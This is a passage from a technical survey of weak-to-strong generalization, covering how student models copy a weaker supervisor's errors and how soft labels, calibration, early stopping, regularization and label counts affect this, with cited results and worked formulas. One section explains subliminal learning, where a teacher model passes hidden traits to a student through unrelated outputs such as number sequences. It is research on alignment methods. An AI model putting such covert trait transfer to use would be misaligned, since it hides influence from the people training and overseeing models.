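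Xu and colleagues tested this by shrinking the supervisor's probabilities towards 0.5 without changing its preferred answers. The student's accuracy fell quickly with ordinary cross-entropy, but with reverse cross-entropy it stayed high even after they shrank each probability's distance from 0.5 to a thousandth of its original size, so that 0.9 became 0.5004. The supervisor's answers alone were therefore enough to train a good student in these experiments, but accuracy doesn't show how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copied.

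When students were trained on the supervisor's original probabilities, the better loss depended on the task. On helpfulness, where students were 66 to 69% accurate, reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy in all six comparisons. On harmlessness, where they were 93 to 96% accurate, reverse cross-entropy did better in only one of six. A loss that used reverse cross-entropy for the least confident labels and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest beat ordinary cross-entropy alone in all 12 comparisons, often by less than half a percentage point.

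### Calibration

Soft labels protect the student from the supervisor's mistakes only if the supervisor is less confident when it is wrong. A well-calibrated supervisor's probabilities match its accuracy, so about 45 of every 100 labels it gives with a probability of 0.55 are wrong, compared with about five of every 100 at 0.95.

Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. They trained students on only the 5 to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, about 60% accurate, but was no longer useful at 70 to 80%. The loss of at least 80% of the examples may outweigh the gain in label quality.

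A supervisor can be well calibrated on average and still make confident systematic errors. If reviews with negations are rare, a supervisor that ignores negation can assign a probability of 0.95 to the wrong label for these reviews and still be nearly calibrated overall. Soft labels would then do little to keep the student from copying the mistake.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove limits on how far a student can move away from its supervisor. Let D be the average forward KL between the two models. Measuring each model's error as its KL divergence from the truth, they show that:

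difference between the two models' errors ≤ C√D

where C is a constant. A similar bound applies to calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For two-answer tasks, it becomes:

difference between the two models' calibration errors ≤ √(1 − exp(−D))

Under both bounds, a student that closely matches its supervisor can't be much better or much worse than it. The calibration bound is loose in practice. If D is 0.01, it allows a difference of 0.10, while the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, used as supervisors, had calibration errors of only 0.04 to 0.05.

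On the harmlessness task, larger students had higher calibration errors. Training them for more epochs reduced D and brought their accuracy and calibration error closer to the supervisor's. Both fell, because the supervisor was less accurate but better calibrated than the students. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a student has avoided its supervisor's mistakes.

### Subliminal learning

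The judges that passed on a preference for an animal through their choices are an example of subliminal learning, in which a model's outputs transmit a trait unrelated to their content. Cloud and colleagues introduced the term in 2025. In their experiments, the teacher generated the training data itself, and number sequences were enough to pass on the preference even after the researchers removed explicit references to the animal (Tang, Anand and Paulo, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives a shared base model as the condition for this transmission, meaning that both models start from the same pretrained weights.

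A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a little fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by Δ. In the linear approximation used earlier for training speed, this changes its output on any input x by Δ · s(x), where s(x) lists the sensitivity of the output to each weight. A student that still has the original weights has the same sensitivities. One training step on the teacher's outputs, with squared error and learning rate η, changes the student's weights by:

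step = η × sum over training inputs of (Δ · s(x)) × s(x)

To see whether this step moves the student towards the teacher's new weights, multiply it by Δ:

step · Δ = η × sum over training inputs of (Δ · s(x))²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models have different weights, their sensitivities differ, so the guarantee no longer holds.

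Several experiments are consistent with this condition. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was 97.6% accurate at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model became about 17 percentage points better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

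However, Tang and colleagues detected transfer between different models. They trained many small students on number sequences, which act as hard labels because they contain only the numbers the teacher chose. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the typical increase in probability in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
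|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer does not require shared weights, but transfer through hard labels is usually much weaker without them. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

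Soft labels passed on the preference more consistently and with less training. In this version, the student continued ordinary passages of text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. It also transferred from weak to strong models, from a teacher with 160 million parameters to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion.

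Much of this transfer may come from the teacher's probabilities for animal names rather than from a signal hidden in unrelated outputs. The teacher assigns these probabilities even when the text never mentions an animal. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, almost nothing transferred from the 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student.

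In standard weak-to-strong experiments, supervisor and student differ in size, so they can't share all their weights. Two-answer labels also contain no probabilities for unrelated words. Subliminal transfer is therefore probably a small part of the copying in these experiments, and the theory doesn't predict it from human labels. It could matter more if developers train a fresh copy of a model on labels from an earlier fine-tuned copy. EleutherAI tried this by retraining its strong student from the same base model on the previous student's labels, but two rounds did not consistently improve performance.

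## Early stopping

Early stopping leaves the labels and the loss unchanged and ends training before the student has fully fitted the labels. It helps if the student learns the task before it learns the supervisor's errors.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Burns and colleagues measured their students' accuracy on ground truth throughout training. In reward modelling, accuracy typically kept rising until the end of the epoch if the student wasn't much larger than its supervisor. When the difference in size was greater, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end. Because students saw each comparison only once, this early fall suggests that they were learning the supervisor's errors, not memorising labels. The curves compare each student with its own peak, so they don't show whether larger students repeat more of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones.

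Burns and colleagues compared the students' final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best one. The final checkpoint's PGR was typically about 5 percentage points lower in reward modelling and 15 points lower on the language tasks. When they instead chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on held-out weak labels, it was still 10 points below the best on the language tasks. There was most to gain where the gap between student and supervisor was largest. In those cases, stopping on ground truth beat stopping on weak labels by about 15 points, or about 5 with the confidence loss.

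These differences are smaller when measured in accuracy. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling model 87%, 15 points of PGR correspond to about 2.6 points of accuracy, and 5 points of PGR to about 0.9.

The OpenAI experiments also used different stopping rules for different tasks. Only the language tasks used early stopping, based on held-out weak labels. The reward models trained for one full epoch and the chess models for five.

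Using ground truth to decide when to stop training isn't a usable method, because the experiment simulates a situation where nobody can supply the correct answers. Burns and colleagues call it cheating. They also note that their best scores may be slightly too high, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the model's true accuracy.

A small set of correct labels may not be enough for choosing a checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers on 10% of questions, and one is 2.6 points more accurate than the other. It would take about 600 correct labels for that difference to be twice its standard error. For a difference of 0.9 points, it would take about 5,000. Developers with that many correct labels could also train the student on them.

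### Two speeds of learning

Suppose the supervisor's scores are the sum of a signal, which is correct, and an error. The student could learn both completely, but it learns them at different speeds. As in the earlier analysis of training speed, the share it has learned by time t is:

share learned = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

Let the signal's rate be 1 and the error's rate 0.1. At time 3, the student has learned 95% of the signal and 26% of the error. If the signal has a strength of 1 and the error a strength of 0.5, the supervisor's risk is 0.5² = 0.25. The student's risk comes from the signal it hasn't learned yet and the error it has already learned:

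student's risk = exp(−2t) + 0.25 × (1 − exp(−0.1t))²

| Time | Signal learned | Error learned | Student's risk | Student's risk with the rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% | 0.138 | 0.919 |
| 3 | 95% | 26% | 0.019 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 100% | 63% | 0.100 | 0.385 |
| 30 | 100% | 95% | 0.226 | 0.252 |

Around time 3, the student's risk is less than a tenth of its supervisor's. After that it rises towards 0.25, because only the supervisor's error is left to learn.

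In the last column, the error is easier to learn than the signal, as with a shortcut such as length. At time 3, the student has learned 95% of the error and only 26% of the signal. Its risk falls towards 0.25 but never goes below it, so no stopping time makes the student better than its supervisor.

Pretraining affects which of these cases applies because it determines how quickly the student can learn the task. In their pretraining study, Yao and colleagues simulated fine-tuning for 2,000 steps, compared with only 30 in another experiment. A student whose starting point was poorly aligned with the target (an alignment of 0.1) never overtook its supervisor. Students with an alignment of at least 0.7 quickly overtook theirs, then levelled off.

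### A theorem for students that could copy everything

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that stopping the student's training at the right time can remove most of the supervisor's error, even if the student could copy all of it. The supervisor and student are both networks with fixed random features, like those in the earlier analyses of bias and variance. The supervisor has few features and unlimited correct labels, and it reaches the lowest risk possible with those features. In the main analysis, the student has infinitely many features and unlimited labels from the supervisor.

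The theorem depends on where the supervisor's error lies:

1. Inputs vary a lot along some directions and little along others. Gradient descent learns the prominent directions first.
2. The correct score depends only on prominent directions.
3. The supervisor has too few features to represent these directions separately. Its best fit to the correct scores therefore also puts weight on many less prominent directions, where it should have none.
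4. The student learns the prominent directions early. If it stops before it has learned much about the others, it leaves out most of the supervisor's error.
5. If training continues to the end, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly.

Let T be the stopping time, a the speed at which the student learns the slowest direction the target may use, and b its speed on the next direction, which the target doesn't use. On a scale where always predicting zero has a risk of 1, a simple version of the bound is:

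student's risk ≤ [1 − κ(1 − b²T²)] × supervisor's risk + exp(−aT) / (2 − exp(−aT))

The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the supervisor's features align with the prominent directions. If the gap between a and b is wide enough, the student's risk is only about 1 − κ times its supervisor's.

For example, let κ be 0.9, a be 1 and the supervisor's risk be 0.2. If b is 0.01, stopping at time 5 guarantees that the student's risk is at most 0.024. If b is 0.1, the bound rises to 0.068. If b is 1, the bound doesn't guarantee improvement at any stopping time.

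The student's gain depends on the data and the type of network. For linear networks with a suitable input distribution, Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's risk is at most roughly the square of the supervisor's, the same kind of improvement that Oliveira and Paquette later analysed. For ReLU networks, they proved that it is at most roughly the supervisor's risk to the power 1.49, provided the inputs have more than 200 dimensions and the features behave like Gaussian ones. They expect the true improvement to be larger. In a simulation with 32-dimensional inputs, a student with 16,384 features learned from supervisors with 16 to 256 features. When training stopped at the best time, the student's risk scaled as the supervisor's to the power of about 1.85. With longer training the advantage shrank, and at convergence the student was no better than its supervisor.

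Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any stopping time. If L is the risk of an optimally trained supervisor, then:

student's risk ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4

A supervisor with a risk of 0.1 could produce a student with a risk as low as 0.009. If the supervisor's risk is 0.5, the student's can't go below 0.19, and if it is 0.9, the student's can't go below 0.65. Early stopping therefore can't produce a good student from a supervisor that has barely learned the task, at least in these networks. A chain of students, each learning from the one before, has a similar limit.

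The supervisor's errors in this theorem are systematic, since they are a fixed function of the input. Early stopping limits how much the student copies them because they are spread over directions that the student learns slowly. A supervisor's preference for longer answers is different, because length is probably a prominent direction for a pretrained student, which the student would learn quickly.

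Another argument for stopping early is that long fine-tuning can damage what the student already knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a two-layer student with a separate group of neurons for each of several tasks. The student trains on weak labels for one task. The paper proves that the neurons for the other tasks have barely changed by the time the student has learned this one, provided those tasks have enough neurons. It presents this as a justification for early stopping, although the result bounds the damage at the end of training and doesn't compare stopping times.

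### When stopping isn't required

The student in Medvedev and colleagues' analysis needs early stopping because it has unlimited weak labels. A student with a limited number may be able to fit every label and still beat its supervisor, as in Wu and Sahai's proof. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied both situations in one model in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and concluded that early stopping is "not strictly required".

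Each input in their model has three patches, like regions of an image. Two contain signals that indicate the correct class, and the third contains only noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The supervisor is a linear network, which can't learn the hard signals because they appear with a positive sign in some inputs and a negative sign in others. It is right half the time on inputs with only hard signals.

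The student is a two-layer network that can learn both easy and hard signals. It learns the hard signals mainly from inputs that contain one signal of each kind. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label these inputs correctly, so the student also gets correct labels for the hard signal.

With few weak labels, the student fits them mostly by memorising the noise patches. Oh and colleagues proved that a student that has fitted every label, including the wrong ones, makes almost no mistakes on new inputs if the number of labels is above a certain threshold. If the number is below a similar threshold, the student misclassifies at least 12% of the inputs that have only hard signals, however long it trains within the period the theorem covers.

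With many labels, the student learns the signals faster than it memorises noise. Oh and colleagues proved that, in this case, the student reaches a point early in training when it answers every training input correctly, even where the weak label is wrong. Its error on new inputs is then close to zero.

They tested all three outcomes with a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate.

| Weak labels | Student's accuracy on new inputs |
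|---|---|
| 75 | Ended close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | Ended above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | Came close to 100% early on, then fell as training continued |

They suggest a reason why accuracy may fall in the last case, though they haven't proved that it must. Once the student fits the correct labels with high confidence, those labels contribute little to further updates. The wrong labels still have a high loss, so they begin to dominate the updates, and the student unlearns the hard signals. More labels from the same supervisor can therefore make the stopping time more important.

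A test on real images gave weaker support. Oh and colleagues joined handwritten digits into pairs, dimmed some digits to 2% of their brightness to make them hard, and added noise around the edges. All students trained for 300 epochs. With 500 weak labels, the student was on average 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 labels, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The pattern matches the theory, but the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points across five runs, so chance could explain part of the differences.

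### Why held-out weak labels reward copying

Developers usually decide when to stop training by checking the model on a validation set, made up of examples the model wasn't trained on. In weak-to-strong training, the weak supervisor normally labels these examples too, so the validation score only measures how closely the student agrees with the supervisor, and a student that copies it perfectly gets the highest score.

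Despite this, there is a well-known result that validation sets with wrong labels are reliable. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved it for class-dependent noise. The simplest case is a two-answer task where chance flips 30% of the validation labels. If the student answers a question correctly, it matches the label 70% of the time. If it answers incorrectly, it matches the label 30% of the time. Therefore:

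validation score = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × (1 − accuracy) = 0.3 + 0.4 × accuracy

The score rises with the student's real accuracy, so the checkpoint with the highest expected score is also the most accurate. The theorem extends this to any number of classes, as long as, within each class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong label. It also assumes that every input has one definite correct answer.

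The calculation works only if flips are equally common on the questions the student gets right and those it gets wrong. Under class-dependent noise, this holds within each class, because the chance of a flip depends only on the class. When the supervisor's errors are systematic, a student that has learned the error function is wrong on the same questions as the validation labels, so its mistakes count as correct answers.

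Suppose a student is 80% accurate at one checkpoint and 77% accurate at a later one. The supervisor answers 700 of 1,000 validation questions correctly. The earlier checkpoint gives the supervisor's answer on 640 of those 700 questions and on 140 of the 300 that the supervisor gets wrong. The later checkpoint gives the supervisor's answer on 680 of the 700 and, because it has learned more of the supervisor's errors, on 210 of the 300.

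| Student | Accuracy | Score with 30% random flips | Score with the supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 80% | 62.0% | 78% |
| Later checkpoint | 77% | 60.8% | 89% |
| Always right | 100% | 70.0% | 70% |
| Exact copy of the supervisor | 70% | 58.0% | 100% |

The randomly flipped labels put all four students in the right order, and the supervisor's labels put them in exactly the reverse order.

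Held-out weak labels can still reveal memorisation. When a student memorises individual labels in a way that disturbs its answers to other inputs, it also agrees less with the supervisor on new inputs. This may explain why early stopping on weak labels raised PGR by a few points in the OpenAI experiments but missed most of the possible gain.

Even with random noise, a validation set has to be fairly large to separate similar checkpoints. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 noisy labels, there is a 99% chance that a classifier's measured score overstates its expected score by no more than 0.048. In the example with 30% flips, that gap corresponds to 12 points of real accuracy. This is a worst-case bound, and comparing checkpoints on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, but the flips still shrink a 3-point difference in accuracy to a 1.2-point difference in score.

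Experiments support the theorem where its conditions hold. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) stops training when accuracy on noisy held-out labels begins to fall. This rule worked on standard image datasets with common kinds of artificial noise, including asymmetric noise, where some classes have more errors than others. Chen and colleagues selected a network by its score on noisy validation labels and trained a new one on its predictions. This method outperformed many existing ones, including on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with real labelling errors. Noisy validation can therefore help even when errors aren't purely random, but a network can probably reproduce a single trained supervisor's answers more easily than a dataset's labelling errors.

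Researchers who have correct test labels can measure how much performance they lose by validating on noisy ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three scores for each method: the best test accuracy at any epoch, the average over the last few epochs, and the accuracy at the epoch chosen using the noisy validation set. The loss is the difference between the first and third scores. For OpenAI's language tasks, the corresponding difference was the 10 points of PGR between stopping on ground truth and stopping on weak labels.

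A validation set labelled by a different model would help if that model's mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's. The student's copied errors would then lower its score, much as they do with random flips. But even language models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so a second model would remove only part of the problem.

### Stopping rules without a validation set

Some stopping rules use only the training data. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) chooses when to stop by tracking how much a network's predictions on its training examples change during training, a measure of stability it calls prediction changes. The method needs no correct labels and no held-out set, so all the data can go into training.

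Developers could also stop training when susceptibility, the measure by Forouzesh and colleagues, starts to rise. It rises when a network becomes quicker to fit random labels, which is a sign that the network has been memorising.

These stopping rules suit errors that the student has to memorise one at a time, because fitting such errors looks different from ordinary learning. A systematic error may not produce this difference. If a student learns to mark negated reviews as negative while it learns the rest of the task, training has no separate phase for a stopping rule to detect. The student's predictions may also become stable once it has copied the supervisor completely.

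Stopping after a fixed amount of training requires no signal, but the right amount varies. In the two-speed example it depends on both learning rates, and in the theorem by Medvedev and colleagues it depends on the speeds a and b. Developers can't work out these rates or speeds from the weak labels, because they don't know which parts of the supervisor's answers are errors. The right amount also varies in practice. In the OpenAI curves, a student close to its supervisor in size would lose accuracy by stopping halfway through the epoch, while a much larger one might gain.

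### When large networks don't need to stop

Early stopping may matter less for random errors than researchers usually assume. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". During training, they tracked the error on new pictures of cats and dogs and the error on the cars' random labels.

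As expected, the accuracy of small or shallow networks on new images improved and then declined as they fitted the random labels. Larger and deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after they had fitted all the random labels, and lost almost no accuracy when training continued. The networks ranged from two-layer convolutional networks to deep residual networks, had about 1, 10 or 100 parameters per training image, and were trained for 1,500 epochs.

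The result held when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the training algorithm, the batch size and the number of images, and in some runs raised the share of random labels to 80%. Accuracy varied widely between these runs, but the large networks stayed close to their peak accuracy in each one. When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, some of the deeper networks trained with squared error declined visibly, though less than the shallow networks. With cross-entropy and randomly altered copies of the images, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

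To explain how this can happen, they analysed a simpler learner with fixed features, whose training they could solve exactly. A share ε of its labels are random, and the rest follow a linear rule. The learner's kernel, which measures how similar it considers two inputs, has two relevant parts. The linear part, with strength μ₁, learns the rule that the inputs share. The nonlinear part, with strength μ⋆, lets the learner fit individual labels with little effect on other inputs. Early stopping helps exactly when:

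μ₁ / μ⋆ > 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This gives a phase diagram, a map of the settings in which the learner behaves differently:

| Balance between the two parts | Best time to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear part above the threshold | Before all labels are fitted | Further training lowers accuracy |
| Exactly at the threshold | Never | The best accuracy of any kernel in the family at any time |
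| Linear part below the threshold | Never | Accuracy keeps improving but stays below the best possible |

The threshold is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%. More noise therefore makes early stopping useful for more kernels. The number of training examples doesn't change the threshold, but it does affect how much the learner loses by continuing to train. In one example, with a ratio of 0.73, stopping helped only if more than about 26% of the labels were random, and the gain was a few tenths of a percentage point.

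A learner that gains nothing from early stopping may still learn the rule less well than it could, because it is below the threshold, where its nonlinear part is too strong. When stopping does help, a well-chosen penalty on large weights helps more than any stopping time and gives the best accuracy in the table.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't explain how deep networks arrive at a favourable balance, since those networks learn their own features. They also find the best stopping times by measuring accuracy against ground truth, so their results are an upper limit on what early stopping could achieve.

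The random labels are the main difference from weak-to-strong training. A network can memorise them without changing its other answers, but if it learns a systematic error, it repeats that error on every new input that fits the pattern, however large the network is. So the results are compatible with the decline that Burns and colleagues saw in much larger pretrained students. If those students also lose little by memorising random errors, any further benefit from early stopping would come mostly from avoiding systematic ones, and held-out weak labels can't show when to stop for that.

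## Limiting the student's capacity and its supply of weak labels

Early stopping limits how long a student trains. Developers can also limit which functions the student can learn, or how many weak labels it sees. A student that can't fit both the task and the supervisor's errors has to leave something out, and developers hope it leaves out the errors.

A penalty on large weights shows when this works. Suppose a student predicts a score from several uncorrelated features, and its loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights. With plenty of weak labels, it learns only part of what the supervisor's scores contain along each feature:

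share learned = v / (v + λ)

Here v is the variance of the feature. The penalty has little effect on a feature that varies widely, because a small weight on it is enough to change the output a lot. For a feature that hardly varies, the student would need a large weight, which the penalty prevents.

In this example, the correct score depends on a feature with variance 1, and the supervisor's error depends on a feature with variance 0.01. As in the earlier example with two speeds, the signal has a strength of 1 and the error a strength of 0.5, so the supervisor's risk is 0.25. With λ at 0.1, the student learns 91% of the signal and 9% of the error, and its risk is about 0.01. If the variances are swapped, it learns 9% of the signal and 91% of the error, and its risk is 1.03, slightly worse than always predicting zero. The limit therefore helps only if the errors are harder for the student to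 express than the task.

### Ways to limit a student

Weight decay applies this kind of penalty by shrinking the weights slightly at every training step. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each step, so the network can't rely on precise combinations of them.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix:

new weights = W + BA

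If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, about 0.4% as many as W.

A linear probe is stricter because it leaves the network itself unchanged and trains only about 4,000 parameters in a model of this width. Reducing the number of weak labels gives the student less information about the supervisor's errors, but doesn't restrict the functions the student can learn.

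LoRA still leaves the student with a lot of capacity. Rank-8 corrections to 200 such matrices contain 13 million adjustable numbers, far more than the number of weak labels in most experiments, so the student could still memorise the labels. It may need even less capacity to learn a simple systematic error. For example, if a preference for longer answers corresponds to a single direction in the student's features, a rank-1 correction could add it.

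### Results with language models

Burns and colleagues tried several of these limits on the students in their 2023 experiments. Stronger weight decay and dropout brought no significant improvement, and neither did LoRA at any rank they tried. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole model, which is meant to protect the pretrained features, didn't help either. Nor did averaging the student's weights over training. They did not tune these methods optimally, and say that some might work with more effort.

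They suggest that there was little copying for the limits to prevent, because these students were already bad at imitating the weak labels. Regularisation could matter more for a student that fits its supervisor's labels well. Poor imitation can't be the whole explanation, though. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points on the same language tasks, so there was some copying left to prevent. The limits may have hindered learning of the useful signal about as much as copying of the errors.

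One very strict limit did work for the largest students. Burns and colleagues put five weakly labeled examples in the prompt and left the student's weights unchanged. On seven language tasks, small students did poorly, but the largest matched or beat students fine-tuned on the weak labels in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better. Prompting may also have had an unfair advantage, because the pretraining data probably contained similar questions.

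In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter student, EleutherAI trained probes on the weak labels, using features from the middle layer of the pretrained student. One kind was a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights. The other answered each question with the average weak label of the 50 training examples whose features were most similar. The neighbours' labels then outweigh an isolated mistake, as in the theory by Lang and colleagues.

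EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- as replacements for the student
- as filters, to find the 10% of weak labels that the probe disagreed with most and drop them before training the student
- as relabellers, to give the student the probe's answers in place of the supervisor's

All three did poorly compared with ordinary training on the weak labels. The probes beat the student on a few datasets and did very badly on others. Averaging over more than 50 neighbours, which is a stronger limit, gradually improved performance on some datasets but steadily lowered it on most. EleutherAI also tried training the student only on examples it was still unsure about, but found no convincing improvement.

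EleutherAI concludes that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks, but warns that larger models could behave differently. EleutherAI trained every model with LoRA at rank 8 and didn't compare it with full fine-tuning, so the experiments don't show whether LoRA helps.

Restricting the labels has worked better on images, where Liu, Dong and Lei retrained students on only their most confident examples. But selecting by confidence also changed the mix of examples, which a random reduction would not do.

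### Correcting a supervisor with too small a penalty

The case for limits is clearer in theory. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that are both linear models with a penalty on their weights. The supervisor trains on correct scores with random noise added. If its penalty is too small, it fits some of the noise, and its weak labels contain the resulting errors. The best penalty for the supervisor is:

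best penalty = noise variance × number of features / number of labels

For example, suppose the supervisor has twice as many labels as features and no penalty, and the noise has the same variance as the correct scores. The supervisor's risk is then 1, no better than always predicting zero. The best penalty would be 0.5.

A student with unlimited weak labels and a penalty of 1 learns weights exactly half the size of the supervisor's. Halving the weights loses half of the signal, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the student's risk. It also halves the supervisor's error, which adds another 0.25. The student's risk is therefore 0.5, half the supervisor's. With its best penalty, the supervisor alone would have had a risk of about 0.41, lower than the student's.

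Moniri and Hassani prove that a penalty can make the student better than the supervisor only if the supervisor's own penalty is below its best value. In that case, the outcome depends on the number of weak labels. With more labels than features, any sufficiently small penalty helps the student. With fewer labels than features, the student has already lost some information, so its penalty has to fall within a certain range, and for some supervisors no penalty works.

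These results assume that the penalty applies equally to all weights. A student can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor if its penalty falls mainly on weights that the task doesn't need. Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining or a more suitable architecture could have this effect.

### How many labels, and how wide a student

Zeinalpour and Najafi remove the penalty. They train each student until it fits the weak labels as closely as it can, and when several solutions fit equally well, training yields the one with the smallest weights. The only limits on the student are the number of weak labels and, in the second part of the analysis, the number of features.

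In the first part, the student and the supervisor have the same features, so neither is stronger. With 400 features, 400 weak labels are enough for the student to reproduce the supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, it keeps only a share of what the supervisor has learned along each direction in the data. These shares add up to the number of labels, so with 100 labels the student keeps an average of 25% across 400 directions. The share is larger along prominent directions. If those contain most of the signal, the student loses more of the supervisor's error than of the task.

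Zeinalpour and Najafi tested this in simulations with 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 noisy labels. The table shows how many weak labels the student needed to beat its supervisor, which was always fewer than 400.

| How fast the variance falls from one direction to the next | Noise variance in the supervisor's training labels | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| More slowly | 0.5 | 16 or more | 18 or more |
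| More slowly | 2 | Any number | Any number |
| Faster | 0.5 | 34 or more | 39 or more |
| Faster | 2 | 1 to 3, or 29 or more | 1 or 2, or 30 or more |

In the last row, the student outperforms the supervisor in two separate ranges of label counts. When the supervisor has fitted a lot of noise, a student with very few labels can improve on it by discarding nearly everything the supervisor learned. With slightly more labels, the student picks up enough of the noise to do worse than the supervisor, and with 29 or more it picks up enough of the signal to do better again.

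In the second part, the student and the supervisor each have their own random features. The correct score depends on 20 prominent directions out of 400, and each of the other 380 has only about 0.5% as much variance. The supervisor has 16 features and unlimited correct labels, so all of its error comes from having too few features. Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas then give these ranges:

| Fixed | Student beats its supervisor with |
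|---|---|
| 320 student features | About 45 to 143 weak labels, or more than 649 |
| 200 weak labels | About 26 to 94 student features, or more than 430 |

Whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student filters out. In the first row, a student with 45 to 143 labels has fewer labels than features. With more labels it would learn more of the error, so the number has to stay within a range. Above 649 labels, the features are scarcer. With only 320 features, the student can't reproduce functions of all 400 directions no matter how many labels it has, and more labels only make its fit more precise.

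Between these ranges, the numbers of labels and features are too close. The student then has just enough freedom to fit every label, often with very large weights, which turn small errors into large ones on new inputs. The second row follows the same pattern with the roles reversed.

A student with fewer than 20 labels or fewer than 20 features can't recover the signal and always does worse than its supervisor. A student with more than 400 of both copies its supervisor exactly. The student also needs more features than its supervisor to outperform it.

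A developer who tried only a few settings could easily be misled. With 320 features, for example, the student would beat its supervisor with 100 labels, lose to it with 300 and beat it again with 1,000. Simulations with 400 directions closely followed the formulas, except where the numbers of labels and features were nearly equal. A developer can't use the formulas to choose the number of labels for a fine-tuned language model, because nobody knows how many directions its task depends on, and its features change during training.

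### When the supervisor leaves something out

Some of a supervisor's mistakes come from what it has failed to learn. Limiting the student can't supply this missing information, though it can filter out something the supervisor has added to the labels. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses an extreme case, in which the correct answer depends on a factor that the supervisor cannot represent at all.

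The correct function, the supervisor and the student are all two-layer networks. Hara and Hino track two errors, each half the mean squared difference between two networks. The imitation error compares the student with the supervisor, and the task error compares the student with the correct function. They vary the student's size from one to eight hidden units, the complexity of the correct function from two to twelve units, and the strength of the missing factor.

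The missing factor never appears in the weak labels, so its strength has no effect on what the student learns. Without the factor, the imitation error and the task error are equal. As the factor becomes stronger, the task error rises while the imitation error stays exactly the same. At the highest strength tested, and with the most complex correct function, the task error was about 0.27 higher than the imitation error.

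Larger students imitated the supervisor better, with imitation error falling from as high as 0.34 with one hidden unit to about 0.09 for large students. But the gap between imitation and the task hardly changed with the student's size, because most of it came from the part of the correct function that the supervisor lacked. Hara and Hino recommend improving the supervisor in this situation. Making the student smaller would only add imitation error to the existing gap.

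Their student starts with no knowledge of the task. A pretrained student might already represent the missing factor, and the weak labels might then be enough to teach it to use that factor. Their result therefore describes what a student can learn from the labels alone.

### Label supply in language-model distillation

In the theory, more weak labels can make a student worse by letting it copy the supervisor more completely, including its errors. Distillation experiments give some support for this, although most were designed for strong teachers and smaller students.

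In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on another model's probabilities for each next token. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the student could be larger or smaller than its teacher. In some cases the student predicted real text better than its teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) also found that a weaker teacher can help a stronger student during pretraining, and that a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student.

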